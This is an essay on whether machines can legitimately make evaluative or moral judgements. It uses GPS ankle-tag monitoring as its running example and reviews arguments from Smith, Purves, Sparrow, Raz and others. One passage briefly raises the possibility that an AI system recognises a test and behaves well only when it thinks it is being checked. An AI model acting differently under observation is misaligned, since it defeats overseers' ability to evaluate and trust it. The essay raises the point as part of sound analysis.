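# Whether automated systems can legitimately take over evaluative or moral judgement from people

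## Detecting, classifying, interpreting and judging

Automated judgement is the use of a machine to decide whether something a person did was good, bad, acceptable or deserving of a response. Software already monitors and sorts a great deal of human behaviour for courts, employers, schools, banks and online platforms. In some of these settings, its output leads to a penalty with little or no human thought in between. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists disagree about how far this can and should go.

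Some of the disagreement comes from the word "judgement", which people use for at least four tasks. *Detection* is registering that a specified signal or pattern is present. *Classification* is assigning the detected event to a predefined category. *Interpretation* is working out what the event meant in context, including what the person was doing and why. *Evaluative judgement* is concluding that something is good, bad, acceptable, blameworthy or deserving of a response. Moral judgement is one kind of evaluative judgement. A *verdict* is the output of an evaluative judgement, whether a person or a machine issues it.

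Electronic tagging involves detecting, classifying, interpreting and judging. *Electronic monitoring* (2026), by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, describes it as using technology to check remotely where people are and whether they are keeping to the conditions of a community order, bail or release from prison. The number of people monitored this way had reached 27,847 by June 2026, according to the Criminal Justice Joint Inspectorates' *Electronic monitoring in practice*, and the Ministry of Justice expects to tag up to 22,000 more each year from 2027.

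### One alert from an ankle tag

Suppose a man has left prison on condition that he stays inside one zone of his city. He wears an ankle tag that records his GPS position once a minute. One evening the tag records a point 40 metres outside the zone. The next two points are also outside, and the one after that is back inside.

Strictly speaking, the system detects that a device is on the wrong side of a line somebody drew on a map.

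The classification is "zone breach". Monitoring systems have a list of alert types and a rule for each. The Commonwealth of Massachusetts' *Global Positioning System Monitoring Alerts* includes one for a tag that accumulates 20 minutes of motion in an hour without receiving a satellite signal, and others for a low battery or an unplugged home beacon. Such a rule can classify an event correctly even when nobody knows why it happened.

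Interpretation takes more work, because at least three explanations fit the same three readings. The first is signal drift, in which case the man never left the zone. Privacy International's *Challenge to systemic quality failures of GPS tags*, a campaign group's complaint to the Forensic Science Regulator, puts GPS accuracy at a few metres in good conditions but warns of errors of 100 metres or more where a signal bounces off a tall building. On those figures, 40 metres could easily be a measurement error. The second is that he missed his bus and walked along the road to the next stop, which is outside the zone. The third is that he set out to leave the area and lost his nerve. To choose between these, somebody needs a street map, a bus timetable, some measure of signal quality, the man's record and, probably, his own account.

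The judgement is whether the episode deserves a sanction, and interpretation does not settle this. Even if staff establish beyond doubt that the man missed the bus, one officer may think that three harmless minutes call for no sanction, while another thinks that he accepted the condition, could have waited or telephoned, and deserves a warning. The two officers agree on every fact, including his motive, but reach different verdicts. Action is a further step. An officer may find the man at fault but do nothing more, because recalling him to prison would make him lose his job.

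These stages form a pipeline in which each works on the output of the one before. If the tag records his position wrongly, every later stage goes wrong too, unless someone further along notices.

The Ministry of Justice ran a version of this sequence in a pilot between October 2016 and March 2018, in which staff fitted 586 GPS tags to 570 people. Galisteo, Hillier and colleagues (2019), in *Process evaluation of the Global Positioning System (GPS) Electronic Monitoring Pilot*, counted what happened at each step. The tags and home beacons generated alerts. Police staff at a 24-hour monitoring centre decided whether an alert indicated a technical problem or a potential breach. They had 30 minutes to report a potential breach to a "responsible officer" from the police or probation services, who decided how to respond.

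The centre recorded 3,390 "violations", meaning alerts that might call for action, and referred 2,507 of them. In 62% of the referred cases the officer telephoned the wearer or gave verbal advice. Another 8% brought a warning letter, 18% no further action and 12% enforcement. In 171 cases, about 7% of referrals, the wearer went into custody. So a single label, "potential breach", covered events that ended in a phone call and events that ended in a cell. (The "no further action" figure needs some care, because in most of those cases a report or witness statement still went to the wearer's offender manager or to the police.)

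The breakdown by type also shows where the interpreting took place. Flat batteries accounted for 43% of all violations. They are trivial to detect and classify, but a battery may be flat because the wearer forgot to charge it, the charger was faulty or the wearer wanted to avoid being tracked. Violations of exclusion zones, areas that a wearer must keep out of, are the pilot's closest parallel to the man's three minutes. The centre referred 679 of those 686 violations to an officer and attributed only two to technical causes. A filter had already removed much of the noise, presumably including some signal drift, but officers still did almost all the work of finding out what the remaining events meant.

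The national system that followed does not always allow for that work. The charity Revolving Doors (2026) reported in its summary of the July 2026 audit that only 10–50% of alerts now lead to a breach notification, and that nearly half of recorded outcomes are "no further action". The National Audit Office lists the number of tag breaches that end in enforcement as unknown. Its auditors also saw during visits that serious and minor breaches often received the same treatment (*Electronic monitoring system is not working as intended creating public protection risks*). Police and probation officers often lacked the information or the capacity to respond quickly. Under those conditions, the category can take the place of interpretation.

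### A formal model of monitoring

Johnson, Tucker and Wang (2018), in *Monitoring and Intervention*, proposed a mathematical model general enough to cover factory sensors, cloud computing contracts and offender tags, with tagging as the worked case. Its core is two functions and a rule:

- *Obs* : *Attributes* × *Behaviours* → *Judgement*
- *tc* : *Judgement* → *Boolean*
- *int* : if *tc* then *act*, else *null*

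The observation function *Obs* takes an attribute (a property that somebody wants to check) and a behaviour (data about what the monitored person or thing did). It returns a value for how far the attribute is present, which can be true or false, a number, or a grade such as green, amber or red. The trigger condition *tc* converts this value to true or false. The intervention rule *int* then applies an action *act* if the result is true and does nothing (*null*) otherwise.

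For an alcohol-monitoring tag, Johnson and colleagues grade a wearer by whether the highest blood-alcohol reading falls below, within or above an error margin around the limit set in that person's sentence, with a fourth grade for missing data. Much the same construction fits the man with the ankle tag. His behaviour *x* is a stream of positions, one a minute. Let *D* be the greatest distance in metres that any of those positions lies outside the zone, with *D* = 0 if they are all inside. The attribute *P* is "outside the zone". Suppose that the designers allow a margin of 25 metres for error. Then *Obs*(*P*, *x*) is

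- green if *D* = 0
- amber if 0 < *D* ≤ 25
- red if *D* > 25
- absent if any reading is missing.

Here *D* = 40, so the value is red. With the trigger from the alcohol example, which is false for green and true for everything else, *tc*(red) = true. The rule therefore applies *act*, which in the model only changes stored data, in this case the man's compliance status from green to red. A notification then goes to staff outside the monitoring system. Telephone calls and prison vans belong to what Johnson and colleagues call the "intervention infrastructure".

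Johnson and colleagues call the value that *Obs* returns a "judgement" and the step that produces it an "evaluation", using neither word in its moral sense. "Red" means that *D* is greater than 25, not that going 40 metres outside the zone was wrong, that the man is to blame, or that anyone should respond. They also make it a principle that attributes and judgements must be computable, so a machine can judge, in their sense, by definition. This implies nothing about evaluative judgement. Someone who argues that tagging systems "already make judgements", and so may as well make a few more, is using the word in two different senses.

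The model also takes several things as given, including the attribute. If the attribute were "how many minutes outside" instead of "how far outside", the value for the same walk would be 3. With a trigger set at more than five minutes, the rule would return *null* and no officer would hear of the walk. The mathematics gives no reason to prefer either version. In *People watching*, their informal sequel, Wang and Tucker (2022) place the choice of data outside their analysis and remark that the data become a proxy that replaces the actual behaviour.

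Somebody must also set the trigger and the margin. If the designers had allowed 50 metres for error, the man's walk would have been classified as amber, and a trigger that fires only on red would not have fired. Stricter and looser settings both have drawbacks, for the wearer and for the public, and the functions include no step for weighing them.

The next step is to interpret what the behaviour meant. A function returns one output for one input, so if drift, a missed bus and an abandoned escape all produce the same stream of positions, *Obs* must return the same value for all three, and adjusting the trigger cannot distinguish them. This limit applies to position data alone. A system that also took in signal quality and bus timetables could tell some of these cases apart, so the limit does not prove that machines cannot interpret behaviour.

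Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that tagging involves more than this. They explain that when a wearer breaks a home curfew, staff typically try to contact the person for an explanation. If the explanation is not "acceptable", the wearer counts as having violated the order, and if the violation is "significant", the wearer may go back to court or to prison. Deciding whether an explanation is acceptable or a violation is significant requires evaluative judgement, and no function in the model corresponds to either decision. Wang and Tucker include "reviewing and interpreting judgements" in what they call intervention, but they do not formalise it.

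The formalism does not require anyone to do that review. A designer could attach *act* to a penalty, so that red leads directly to custody. Some programmes have come fairly close to this. In South Dakota's 24/7 Sobriety Program, which Johnson and colleagues describe, people on bail for repeat drink-driving took two breath tests a day, and a failed test was punishable by an immediate 24 hours in jail.

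Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided what a system can automate into information acquisition, information analysis, decision and action selection, and action implementation. Their third category combines the verdict with the choice of response. That may do no harm when designers are choosing which functions to automate and how far, which was the paper's purpose, but it does when the question is who may judge. Finding the man at fault and sending him back to prison are different acts, and a person might accept a machine doing one but not the other. Parasuraman and colleagues add that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. For example, an officer who receives the words "zone breach" has a different task from one who receives a map and three dots.

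### Can it, does it do it well, and may it

For each of the four tasks, we can ask whether a machine can perform it at all, whether it performs it well, and whether it has the right to perform it. People often treat these separate questions as one.

Hardly anyone doubts that machines can detect and classify, but people do dispute how well they do it. The Scottish Government's *Electronic monitoring*, a review of research, cites interviews in England in which tagged people described "false breaches", where the monitoring company contacted them about a violation while they were at home and complying with their conditions. The review cautions that several of its studies are old and that the technology has since improved. Better equipment would resolve this sort of complaint.

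Whether automated systems are capable of evaluative judgement at all is disputed. A program can print the sentence "this deserves a warning", but whether it has thereby judged anything, or has only produced the words that a judge would use, is a philosophical question that better equipment may not answer. The quality of evaluative judgements is also harder to measure. A surveyor can check whether the man was 40 metres outside the zone, but someone checking whether he deserved a warning can only consult other people's verdicts and the arguments for them.

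The right to decide is also distinct from competence in judging. A neighbour who watches the man from a window, knows him well, and correctly concludes that he was trying to leave has judged competently, but has no right to send him to prison. A parole official who misreads the same evening has the power to start a recall, and the mistake does not by itself remove it. People can therefore have competence without the right to decide, or the right without competence, and there is no obvious reason why machines should be different.

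Bad arguments in this area often confuse whether a system can judge well with whether it should be allowed to decide. The argument that a system should decide because it agrees with experienced officers 95% of the time needs the further premise that performing well gives it the right to decide. Opponents of automation make the opposite mistake when they conclude that no machine is able to judge because no machine should send a person to prison.

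### Two senses of legitimacy

A decision-maker has *normative legitimacy* if it has the right to make decisions that others should accept or comply with, and *perceived legitimacy* if the people affected believe it has that right. Political theory has long used this distinction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) traces the descriptive concept, which corresponds to perceived legitimacy, to the sociologist Max Weber, for whom a regime is legitimate when its participants have a certain belief or faith in it. The normative concept refers to a benchmark of acceptability or justification, which a regime can fail to meet however popular it is.

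Surveys can measure perceived legitimacy. Martin and Waldman, in *Governing algorithmic decisions*, gave people short scenarios that varied the type of decision, the procedures governing it, the input data and the errors in its outcomes, and compared algorithmic decisions with similar human ones. The importance of the decision affected how legitimate people thought it was. An agency can learn a good deal from this about the resistance it will meet, but not whether it is entitled to go ahead, since people can put up with a system that has no right to judge them, or resent one that has.

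Not everyone accepts such a sharp distinction. The political theorist David Beetham, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, held that power is legitimate when it "can be justified in terms of" the beliefs of those subject to it. On that view, a justification draws partly on public attitudes, but majority support alone is not enough.

Normative accounts of legitimacy differ on whether a machine could gain the right to decide by performing well. For John Locke, legitimate political authority depended on the consent of the governed and respect for natural law, so a ruler could govern superbly and still lack it. For Joseph Raz, the normal way to justify an authority is to show that people comply better with the reasons that already apply to them if they follow its directives than if they try to work things out for themselves. On this account, good performance can give an authority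 the right to decide. Both men were writing about political authority, which includes tagging because a recall to prison is an act of the state. It is less clear how well their accounts apply to an employer or an online platform.

Four positions on automated judgement follow from different answers to these questions:

- Machines cannot make moral judgements, because judging takes capacities that they lack, and whatever they produce only resembles a verdict.
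- A machine may take over judging wherever its verdicts are better than the ones people would reach without it.
- Accuracy does not give a machine the right to judge, because that right has some other source, such as consent or a decision-maker who can answer to the person judged.
- Machines should do the detecting and people should do the judging, with the line between them drawn somewhere around interpretation.

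## The view that machines cannot make moral judgements

People who hold this view think that judging takes something a program lacks. Few of them deny that a machine could reach the right verdict. But if a program prints "this deserves a warning" about a man wearing an electronic tag, they would say it has not judged him, even if an experienced officer would agree with it. They disagree about what the program lacks. Suggestions include caring how things turn out, responding to moral reasons, having a life to answer for, and being moved by one's own verdict.

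Part of the dispute is about the phrase "moral judgement". In *Machines and Moral Judgment*, Sparks notes that people who work on machine ethics often use it for any judgement with moral significance, such as a risk score or a diagnosis. Asking whether a machine can make that kind of judgement amounts to asking whether we can trust it with the task. Sparks reserves the phrase for judgements with moral content, meaning judgements about what is right or good. A tagging system's "red" label has moral significance but no moral content. The arguments in this section concern judgements with moral content.

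### Smith on reckoning and judgement

Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher who spent much of his career among computer scientists, divided intelligence into two kinds. Smith, in *Reckoning and Judgment*, a talk on the theme of his 2019 book *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, called the first kind reckoning, the calculation at which computers excel. Judgement is dispassionate deliberation "grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action". It must also suit the situation and, as Smith put it in another version of the talk, be "accountable" to it. (The contrast is older. Joseph Weizenbaum put "From Judgment to Calculation" in the subtitle of a book in 1976.)

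Smith argues that anyone who judges must be committed to the world their judgement is about, so that getting it right matters to them. He holds that nothing matters to an AI system, and concludes that AI systems reckon, however brilliantly, but do not judge. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in her tribute *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, quotes the book's claim that our machines represent the world "in ways that matter to us, not to them".

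When a record places the man 40 metres outside his zone, an officer knows that the record is about a person, that he was in some actual place whatever the record shows, and that he could lose his freedom because of a mistake. A good officer is concerned enough to telephone him. A reckoning system processes the coordinates, and would process them the same way if the man did not exist. Smith argues that a system must not only distinguish appearance from reality but also care about the difference, and must take itself to be a knower that could be wrong. He therefore uses "dispassionate" to mean fair and open-minded, not indifferent.

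Smith's conclusion covers AI as people then conceived it, and he did not claim to have shown that no machine could ever judge. Mitchell thinks his conclusion still holds. Language models receive a ready-made account of the world from text that people wrote, and in her view a chatbot has no self for which anything is at stake.

Pamuk (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and the problem of judgment*, replies that Smith's conception of judgement is highly idealised and tells us less than he suggests about when to use AI. People often fall short of it. An officer who sends the same letter for every flat battery so that she can clear sixty alerts before her shift ends is reckoning in Smith's sense. She may still have the capacity for judgement, but if that capacity is what makes people preferable, we would want to know how often they use it.

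"Matters" is also ambiguous. It could refer to a feeling of concern, or it could mean that a system keeps track of whether its picture of the world is accurate and makes an effort to correct it. Some systems already do the second to some extent. *Artificial Persons* (Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, 2026) describes agents built from language models that choose between possible actions, adjust their plans in response to feedback and pursue goals without continuous human guidance. Such an agent could telephone the man. Whether it would feel concern about his answer is a question about consciousness, which Smith's argument does not settle.

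### Whether moral judgement can be written down as rules

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser wanted an objection that no technical progress could remove. Their 2015 paper, *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, is about weapons that choose and attack targets without human control, but its premises are general. The philosopher John Danaher, in *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015), sets out the first of its two arguments, which runs roughly as follows:

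1. A machine can exercise moral judgement only if moral judgement is codifiable, meaning that somebody could reduce it to a complete list of principles.
2. Moral judgement is not codifiable.
3. So a machine cannot exercise moral judgement.

The second premise has respectable support. John McDowell argued in 1979 that however subtle a moral code was, cases would turn up in which applying it mechanically seemed wrong. Jonathan Dancy holds that moral judgement responds to the particulars of each case and does not rest on general principles. *Morality, Machines and the Interpretation Problem* (2021) adds that even a simple rule needs interpreting, because it cannot contain the criteria for its own application.

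Suppose a probation service adopts the rule "warn anyone who deliberately leaves the zone". The rule would be unfair to someone wearing a tag who runs across the boundary to pull a child out of the road, so the service adds an exception for emergencies. Somebody then has to decide whether a friend's panic attack is an emergency. Each amendment contains a word that takes judgement to apply.

The first premise is much weaker. Danaher says that Purves and colleagues spend little time on it, apparently because they think it obvious that computers follow step-by-step instructions. But a system that learns from examples does not need anyone to state the principles. Its programmers give it a large set of cases and a procedure for finding patterns in them. In *Making Moral Machines*, Formosa and Ryan compare this to the board game Go, at which AI systems became experts even though people struggle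 to write down an algorithm for expert play.

A defender could answer that a trained network is still a set of instructions, since every step in it is arithmetic that somebody could in principle write out. That is true, but it changes the meaning of "codifiable", and the argument as it stands fails on either meaning. If the word means "expressible as moral principles", the first premise loses its support, because learning systems do not depend on a list of such principles. If it means "reproducible by some finite procedure", the first premise is safe, but McDowell and Dancy no longer support the second, because they were describing what goes wrong when people apply moral rules. A human brain may itself carry out a procedure that nobody can put into words.

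Purves and colleagues could fall back on their broader claim that a programmed computer cannot have whatever moral judgement requires, whether that is practical wisdom, consciousness or the ability to balance principles and intuitions. They cite the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who argued that explicit instructions could never reproduce the tacit knowledge behind human decisions. But learning systems pick up a good deal that nobody made explicit. Purves and colleagues said that their claims, if correct, would hold for "future iterations of AI into perpetuity". Danaher finds the assumptions behind these claims too uncertain to support a conclusion about all future AI, which seems right.

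Delphi was an AI system that learned from people's verdicts about everyday situations. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) reports the objection from Delphi's critics that an average of moral judgements, which often reflects the majority view, "is not inherently correct". A system trained on officers' past decisions would likewise learn both their good sense and their prejudices. This is a reason to distrust some of its verdicts, but it does not show that the system cannot judge, since children also learn morality from flawed people and some grow up to criticise their teachers.

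### Acting for the right reasons

The other argument in the 2015 paper applies even to a machine that always picks the right target. Just war theory, the tradition on which Purves and colleagues draw, expects those who fight to have the right intentions as well as to do the right thing. Their reasoning is roughly this:

1. Whoever makes life-and-death decisions should make them for the right reasons.
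2. Acting for a reason takes attitudes, such as believing that something counts in favour of an action, and a machine has no such attitudes.
3. So there is always something wrong with leaving these decisions to a machine, even one that makes no mistakes.

To support the first premise, Purves and colleagues imagine a soldier who joins a just war out of hatred for the enemy's ethnic group but shoots only legitimate targets, and a sociopath who fights by the rules without any moral motive. Most of us would be uneasy about an army that had a policy of recruiting such people. Purves and colleagues think deploying autonomous weapons would be much like recruiting the sociopaths. They do not call for an absolute ban, because they accept that other considerations, such as far fewer mistakes, could outweigh this objection.

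Danaher illustrates that concession with a hypothetical soldier who appreciates moral reasons but picks the wrong target 20% of the time, and a machine that appreciates no moral reasons but picks the wrong target 5% of the time. It is hard to insist on using the soldier in that case. Young (2022), in *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?*, similarly argues that real soldiers do not necessarily act ideally. Both replies are about whether to use the machine, and they leave open whether it can act for reasons.

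Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, disputes the second premise and argues that beliefs and desires can produce action without any accompanying feeling. A person can want a marker to write on a whiteboard, for example, without feeling anything in particular about it. Semler sees no good grounds for denying that an agent without consciousness acts for a moral reason when it helps a stranger because it believes helping is right and wants to do what is right.

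Semler also requires that the agent would have acted differently if the reasons had been different. A system that recommends a warning for the tagged man should soften its recommendation if it learns that he left the zone to help someone who had collapsed, and harden it if it learns that he had tried to cut the strap. It should not change its recommendation if it learns which football team he supports. Semler admits that the case for moral understanding without consciousness is partly speculative, since no such agent exists yet.

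Howells-Whitaker and Lazar reach a similar conclusion from the political philosophy of John Rawls. For Rawls, a person with a sense of justice acts "from (and not merely in accordance with)" principles of justice. They argue that he drew this distinction because he was worried about citizens who comply only while it suits them, whereas committed citizens continue to comply when it no longer does. On their reading, to act from a norm is to have a stable disposition to be guided by it, and feeling is only one way of producing that disposition. They therefore find no conceptual bar to a machine without feelings judging and acting by moral norms.

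They also think that machines would be easier to test than people. Researchers could run the same system through a simulated vote many times, placing it sometimes in the majority and sometimes in the minority, and see whether it stuck to fair terms in both. They mention that a system might recognise the test and behave differently, but then set the point aside. It deserves more attention, because a strategic complier behaves well when it thinks somebody is checking. Examining the system's internal workings might help, although they say that science is in its infancy.

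Stability is not enough, since a thermostat is also stable. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar also require a grasp of the norms and an ability to apply them to new cases. They credit the most advanced language models with "considerable normative competence". These models can explain the major moral theories well enough to pass a graduate examination and can pick out what matters morally in an unfamiliar case. The framing of a question also affects their answers less than it affects those of typical human subjects. This competence is real, although tests of moral reasoning give a more detailed and more mixed picture.

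Even so, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar do not believe that current systems have the full capacity. If it does come, they expect it to come from deliberate design. So the premise that a machine cannot act for reasons is unproven, but nobody has yet refuted it by building a machine that clearly does.

### Sparrow on who is speaking

Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, asks what is wrong with taking moral advice from an app. Sparrow imagines Adam, whose father is in a coma. If Adam tells the doctors to stop treatment, his father's organs could save three people. If they continue, his father will probably live another ten years with a reduced quality of life. Adam consults an app trained on ethics journals and interviews with ethicists, does what it suggests, and sleeps soundly. Sparrow compares him with Brian, who uses an app to work out mortgage payments, and Charles, who takes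 a mechanic's word about his car. Sparrow thinks Brian and Charles are sensible, but that Adam's thinking is shallow even if the app gave exactly the advice a panel of experts would have given.

Sparrow explains this with an idea from the philosopher Raimond Gaita, that ethics is personal in a way that mathematics and engineering are not. Anyone competent can do Brian's sum for him, but Adam has to make his own decision, and the remorse will be his rather than the app's if it turns out badly.

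The force of a moral claim also depends partly on who makes it. Some people can stand behind their words, because their lives show that they understand what is at stake and because they know that others may hold them responsible for what they say. The same sentence can be profound when such a person says it and banal when printed on a tea towel. A machine has no life of that kind, and no face or voice to show us whether it is serious or glib. Sparrow infers that a machine can be neither wise nor foolish, and that its advice has no more standing than a book's. A machine also cannot face a moral dilemma of its own, because we cannot make sense of the idea that it feels remorse. Sparrow limits this conclusion to the foreseeable future but struggles to imagine an exception.

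Sparrow thinks that Adam can get the answer wrong, so he does not treat ethics as a matter of opinion. But in his view, sentimental or mean thinking about a moral question is itself a way of being wrong about it, whereas in arithmetic a bad mood is only a possible cause of error.

The best reply separates whether a moral claim is correct from whether the speaker has the standing to make it. The sentence on the tea towel may be true. If the app reminds Adam of a promise he once made his father, he ought to think about that promise, whatever he thinks of the app. Sparrow can accept this, since he allows that books can help us frame a decision. But then the machine's lack of authority is a reason for Adam to do his own thinking, not evidence that anything was wrong with its verdict.

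Adam's choice about his own father is also about as personal as a decision can be, whereas the tagged man deals with an officer whose life history he does not know. Legal systems try to make verdicts independent of who delivers them, so Sparrow's account of authority fits a wise friend better than it fits a magistrate.

One part of it does apply to officials, since a magistrate can be made to answer for a decision. Semler imagines an agent without consciousness that can explain why it acted, acknowledge that it did wrong and offer to compensate the victim. Semler suggests that these abilities may be enough for responsibility, but grants that people who place emotion at the centre of responsibility will not be convinced. Sparrow, who is plainly one of them, concludes that the designers and users of AI do all the ethics involved in its use and are responsible for what it does.

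### Whether a moral judgement must move the one who makes it

If someone says "I ought to visit my mother" but shows no inclination to do so, we may suspect that he does not mean it. *Motivational internalism* is the thesis that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is necessarily motivated, at least a little, to do it, though laziness or fear may defeat that motivation. *Motivational externalists* deny that this connection is necessary. They think most people are moved by their moral judgements because they also want to do what is right, and that someone without that desire could make the same judgement and not be motivated at all.

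The argument against machines adds two premises to internalism:

1. A sincere moral judgement necessarily carries some motivation.
2. Motivation requires feeling.
3. Machines do not feel.
4. So machines produce sentences about morality, but do not make moral judgements.

If externalism is true, the argument fails. A machine could judge that the man deserves a warning and be unmoved, like a human amoralist who knows right from wrong and does not care. Psychopaths are the usual test case. Some philosophers say that psychopaths only repeat moral words, which favours internalism. Semler notes that they may instead fully understand moral concepts but lack the motivation to act on them. Externalism does not show that any machine makes moral judgements, because the machine would still have to understand what it was saying.

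If internalism is true, much depends on the second premise. On some theories, wanting something means being disposed to feel pleasure at the prospect of it, so a machine without feelings wants nothing. On others, it means being disposed to bring the thing about, so a machine might want things. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar point out that the choice between these theories is controversial, and add that a political conception of the person cannot rest on either, because citizens with different philosophies are supposed to share it. This is a good argument about the standards a liberal society may use, but it does not settle which theory of desire is correct.

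Some philosophers tie moral judgement more directly to feeling. Raffaele Rodogno, whose view Semler discusses, holds that nobody can fully grasp "morally wrong" without having felt moral emotions, just as a blind person with a device for detecting light frequencies would miss part of the meaning of "red". Semler answers that this requirement is too strict. The blind person lacks an experience, but it would be odd to say that she lacks the concept. Similarly, someone who has never been a refugee can understand why it matters morally that another person is one. Semler acknowledges the obvious objection that all the people in such examples have felt something.

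Under the version of internalism that does not require feeling, a system makes moral judgements only if its moral verdicts guide what it does. A classifier that prints "deserves a warning" does not meet this condition if the output has no effect on anything else it does. But a link between output and action is not enough. In the formal model of tagging, an output of "red" triggers an action every time, and nobody would call that motivation. The system would have to weigh its verdicts against its other aims and sometimes act on the verdicts instead.

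Sparks finds moral judgements puzzling because in making them we try to get something right, as we do with beliefs, yet they also move us to act, as desires do. He thinks they are useful because they let us step back from whatever we are inclined to do and ask, "yes, but would it be good?" In his account, an agent trained by reinforcement learning, in which a numerical reward shapes its behaviour, is moved by its goal but cannot step back from it in this way. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed machines that start out uncertain about what people want and learn it by watching them. Sparks thinks this is promising but insufficient, because even a machine that was certain what people wanted should be able to ask whether it was right to provide it.

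By that standard, a system trained only to match officers' verdicts does not make moral judgements, because it has no way to ask whether the officers are too harsh. A language model can print that question, but it is harder to establish that its answer could change the model's goal. Sparks still sees no reason why a machine could not question its goal in this way.

### How little might be enough

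Formosa and Ryan avoid many of these difficulties by requiring less of an artificial moral agent. They use the philosopher James Moor's four-level scale. A kettle that can burn someone is at the first level because it has ethical effects. A cash machine that dispenses the correct amount is at the second because it behaves honestly without representing honesty. At the third level, an "explicit ethical agent" represents moral considerations and acts on them. At the fourth, a "full ethical agent" also has consciousness, intentionality and free will. Formosa and Ryan use the term "artificial moral agent" only for the top two levels, and largely set the fourth aside.

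They say a simple explicit agent is already feasible. Their example is a self-driving car that, when a crash is unavoidable, counts the pedestrians in each lane and swerves towards the smaller number, on the grounds that this maximises happiness and that maximising happiness is right. They describe the car as making an explicit, if crude, utilitarian judgement. Sparks would disagree, since the car cannot wonder whether maximising happiness is right. Their disagreement is about how much reflection the word "judgement" implies, and need not extend to anything the car does.

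The case for building such agents does not depend on settling that question. As machines take on more roles in social life, they will meet situations that call for moral skill, and Formosa and Ryan argue that we have good reason to keep developing that skill responsibly. They answer the objection that people disagree about ethics by pointing to areas with enough agreement to start from, such as the rules of war and the principles of medical ethics. Instead of asking whether to build moral machines at all, they would ask which kinds to build, for which settings and for what purposes. Their arguments support making machines sensitive to moral considerations, but do not settle whether a machine should make the final decision.

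### If the verdicts matched the best human ones

The codifiability argument would fail if a machine's verdicts matched those of the best human judges in every case anyone could devise, and its explanations were as good as theirs. This is because either someone would have found a code for moral judgement, or the machine would have matched the judges without one.

Part of Smith's argument would survive. He feared that people would rely on reckoning in situations that call for judgement, and some of that fear is about mistakes, which this machine would make no more often than the best of us. His claim that nothing matters to the machine would be unaffected.

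Purves and colleagues' right-reasons argument applies even to a machine that makes the right choices, so a machine that matched human verdicts would not refute it. Such a machine could still make the argument harder to defend. If it responded correctly to every change in the morally relevant facts, even when it had no sign that anyone was testing it, a defender of the argument would have to say that acting for a reason involves something that no pattern of behaviour could reveal, which is more than we usually require of each other. The argument from motivation would survive only for those who think that a moral judgement requires feeling. Internalists who do not think this would still need to know whether the machine's verdicts guided its own conduct, which good verdicts about other people do not establish.

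Sparrow's argument would be no weaker, because it already assumes the machine can produce the same words as a wise person. It would give the tagged man a reason to want somebody who could answer for his warning, but no reason to think the warning was a mistake.

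## The view that better verdicts justify handing over

If officers wrongly return 15 in every 100 tagged people to prison, and a machine would wrongly return 5, anyone who keeps the officers in charge must justify the ten extra mistakes. This is the central argument for handing over, and it does not depend on whether the machine cares, understands or feels remorse. The argument is limited, because a machine might do better on one kind of case and worse on another.

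The legal philosopher Joseph Raz supplied the best-known reason for thinking that performing better can bring the right to decide.

### Raz's account of authority

Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, asked what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. His answer, the "service conception", treats authority as a service to the people under it. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, sets out its three conditions. Some exceptions aside, A has authority over S on a given matter if and only if:

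1. S would conform better to the reasons that already apply to S by intending to follow A's directives than by not doing so (the *normal justification thesis*).
2. On this matter, it is better for S to conform to those reasons than to decide for herself (the *independence condition*).
3. A's directives come from A's own attempt to weigh those same reasons (the *dependence thesis*).

"Reasons" here are facts that count for or against doing something, whether or not S has noticed them. A hotel guest who obeys a fire officer's order to take the back stairs acts on facts about the front stairs that she cannot see. The order informs her and also gives her a reason to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) distinguishes a practical authority, whose directive is a reason to act, from a theoretical authority, such as a doctor whose diagnosis is a reason to believe something.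 For Raz, a practical authority's directive also gives S a reason to set aside considerations that would otherwise count against obeying.

The first condition can clearly favour a machine, since it compares two ways of deciding, regardless of what A is made of. *Artificial Intelligence, Government Decisions and Legitimate Authority* (Cyr, 2019) applies the condition to government decisions made with AI. Under this condition, a system can also have authority over some people and questions but not others. It might have authority over a new officer with sixty alerts to clear, but not over a colleague who has known the wearer for years. It might also have authority on flat batteries but not on excuses.

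The independence condition is Raz's proviso about matters that people should decide for themselves. Kirby explains that there is value in being part-author of one's own life, so a person can have reason to choose for herself even when somebody else would choose better. That excludes a machine that picks people's careers or spouses, however well the marriages turn out. It may well exclude the app that Sparrow's Adam consults about his father. But no officer's autonomy depends on deciding whether somebody else goes to prison, so the proviso does little to protect officials' jobs. (A community might also have an interest in working out for itself which excuses to accept. Raz's proviso concerns individuals, so that would take a further argument.)

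The dependence thesis is harder for a machine to meet. A model that has learned that people with two missed court dates tend to miss a third has found a correlation, which can hardly be called an attempt to weigh anyone's reasons. A language model that sets out the considerations on each side comes closer, at least in what it writes. Whether an authority needs intentions at all is open to dispute. Rabanos and Spaić (2026), in *The Death of the Legal Author*, list abilities that Raz expects of an authority, such as communicating directives whose content people can identify without weighing the reasons again. They also argue that a text can be law without any intention behind it. If they are right, a lack of intentions does not by itself disqualify a machine.

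Kirby also finds a possible fourth condition in Raz, who wrote in 2006 that "to exist authorities must be knowable", although other passages in his work conflict with this. If he meant this as a condition, a secret risk score has no authority, however good it is, because the people subject to it cannot find out whether it is good.

It also matters who S is. Evidence that a machine judges alerts better than officers do is evidence that officers would do better to follow it. It does not show that the man wearing the tag would conform better to his own reasons by obeying the machine. A probation service could therefore have excellent grounds for relying on the machine, but the machine's authority over the man would still need a different justification.

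### Following a better judge part of the way

If someone is reliably more accurate than you, mixing in your own opinion tends to make you less accurate. Raz and the philosopher Linda Zagzebski made this argument about human authorities, and *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) sets it out against the compromise of treating a machine's verdict as one consideration among several.

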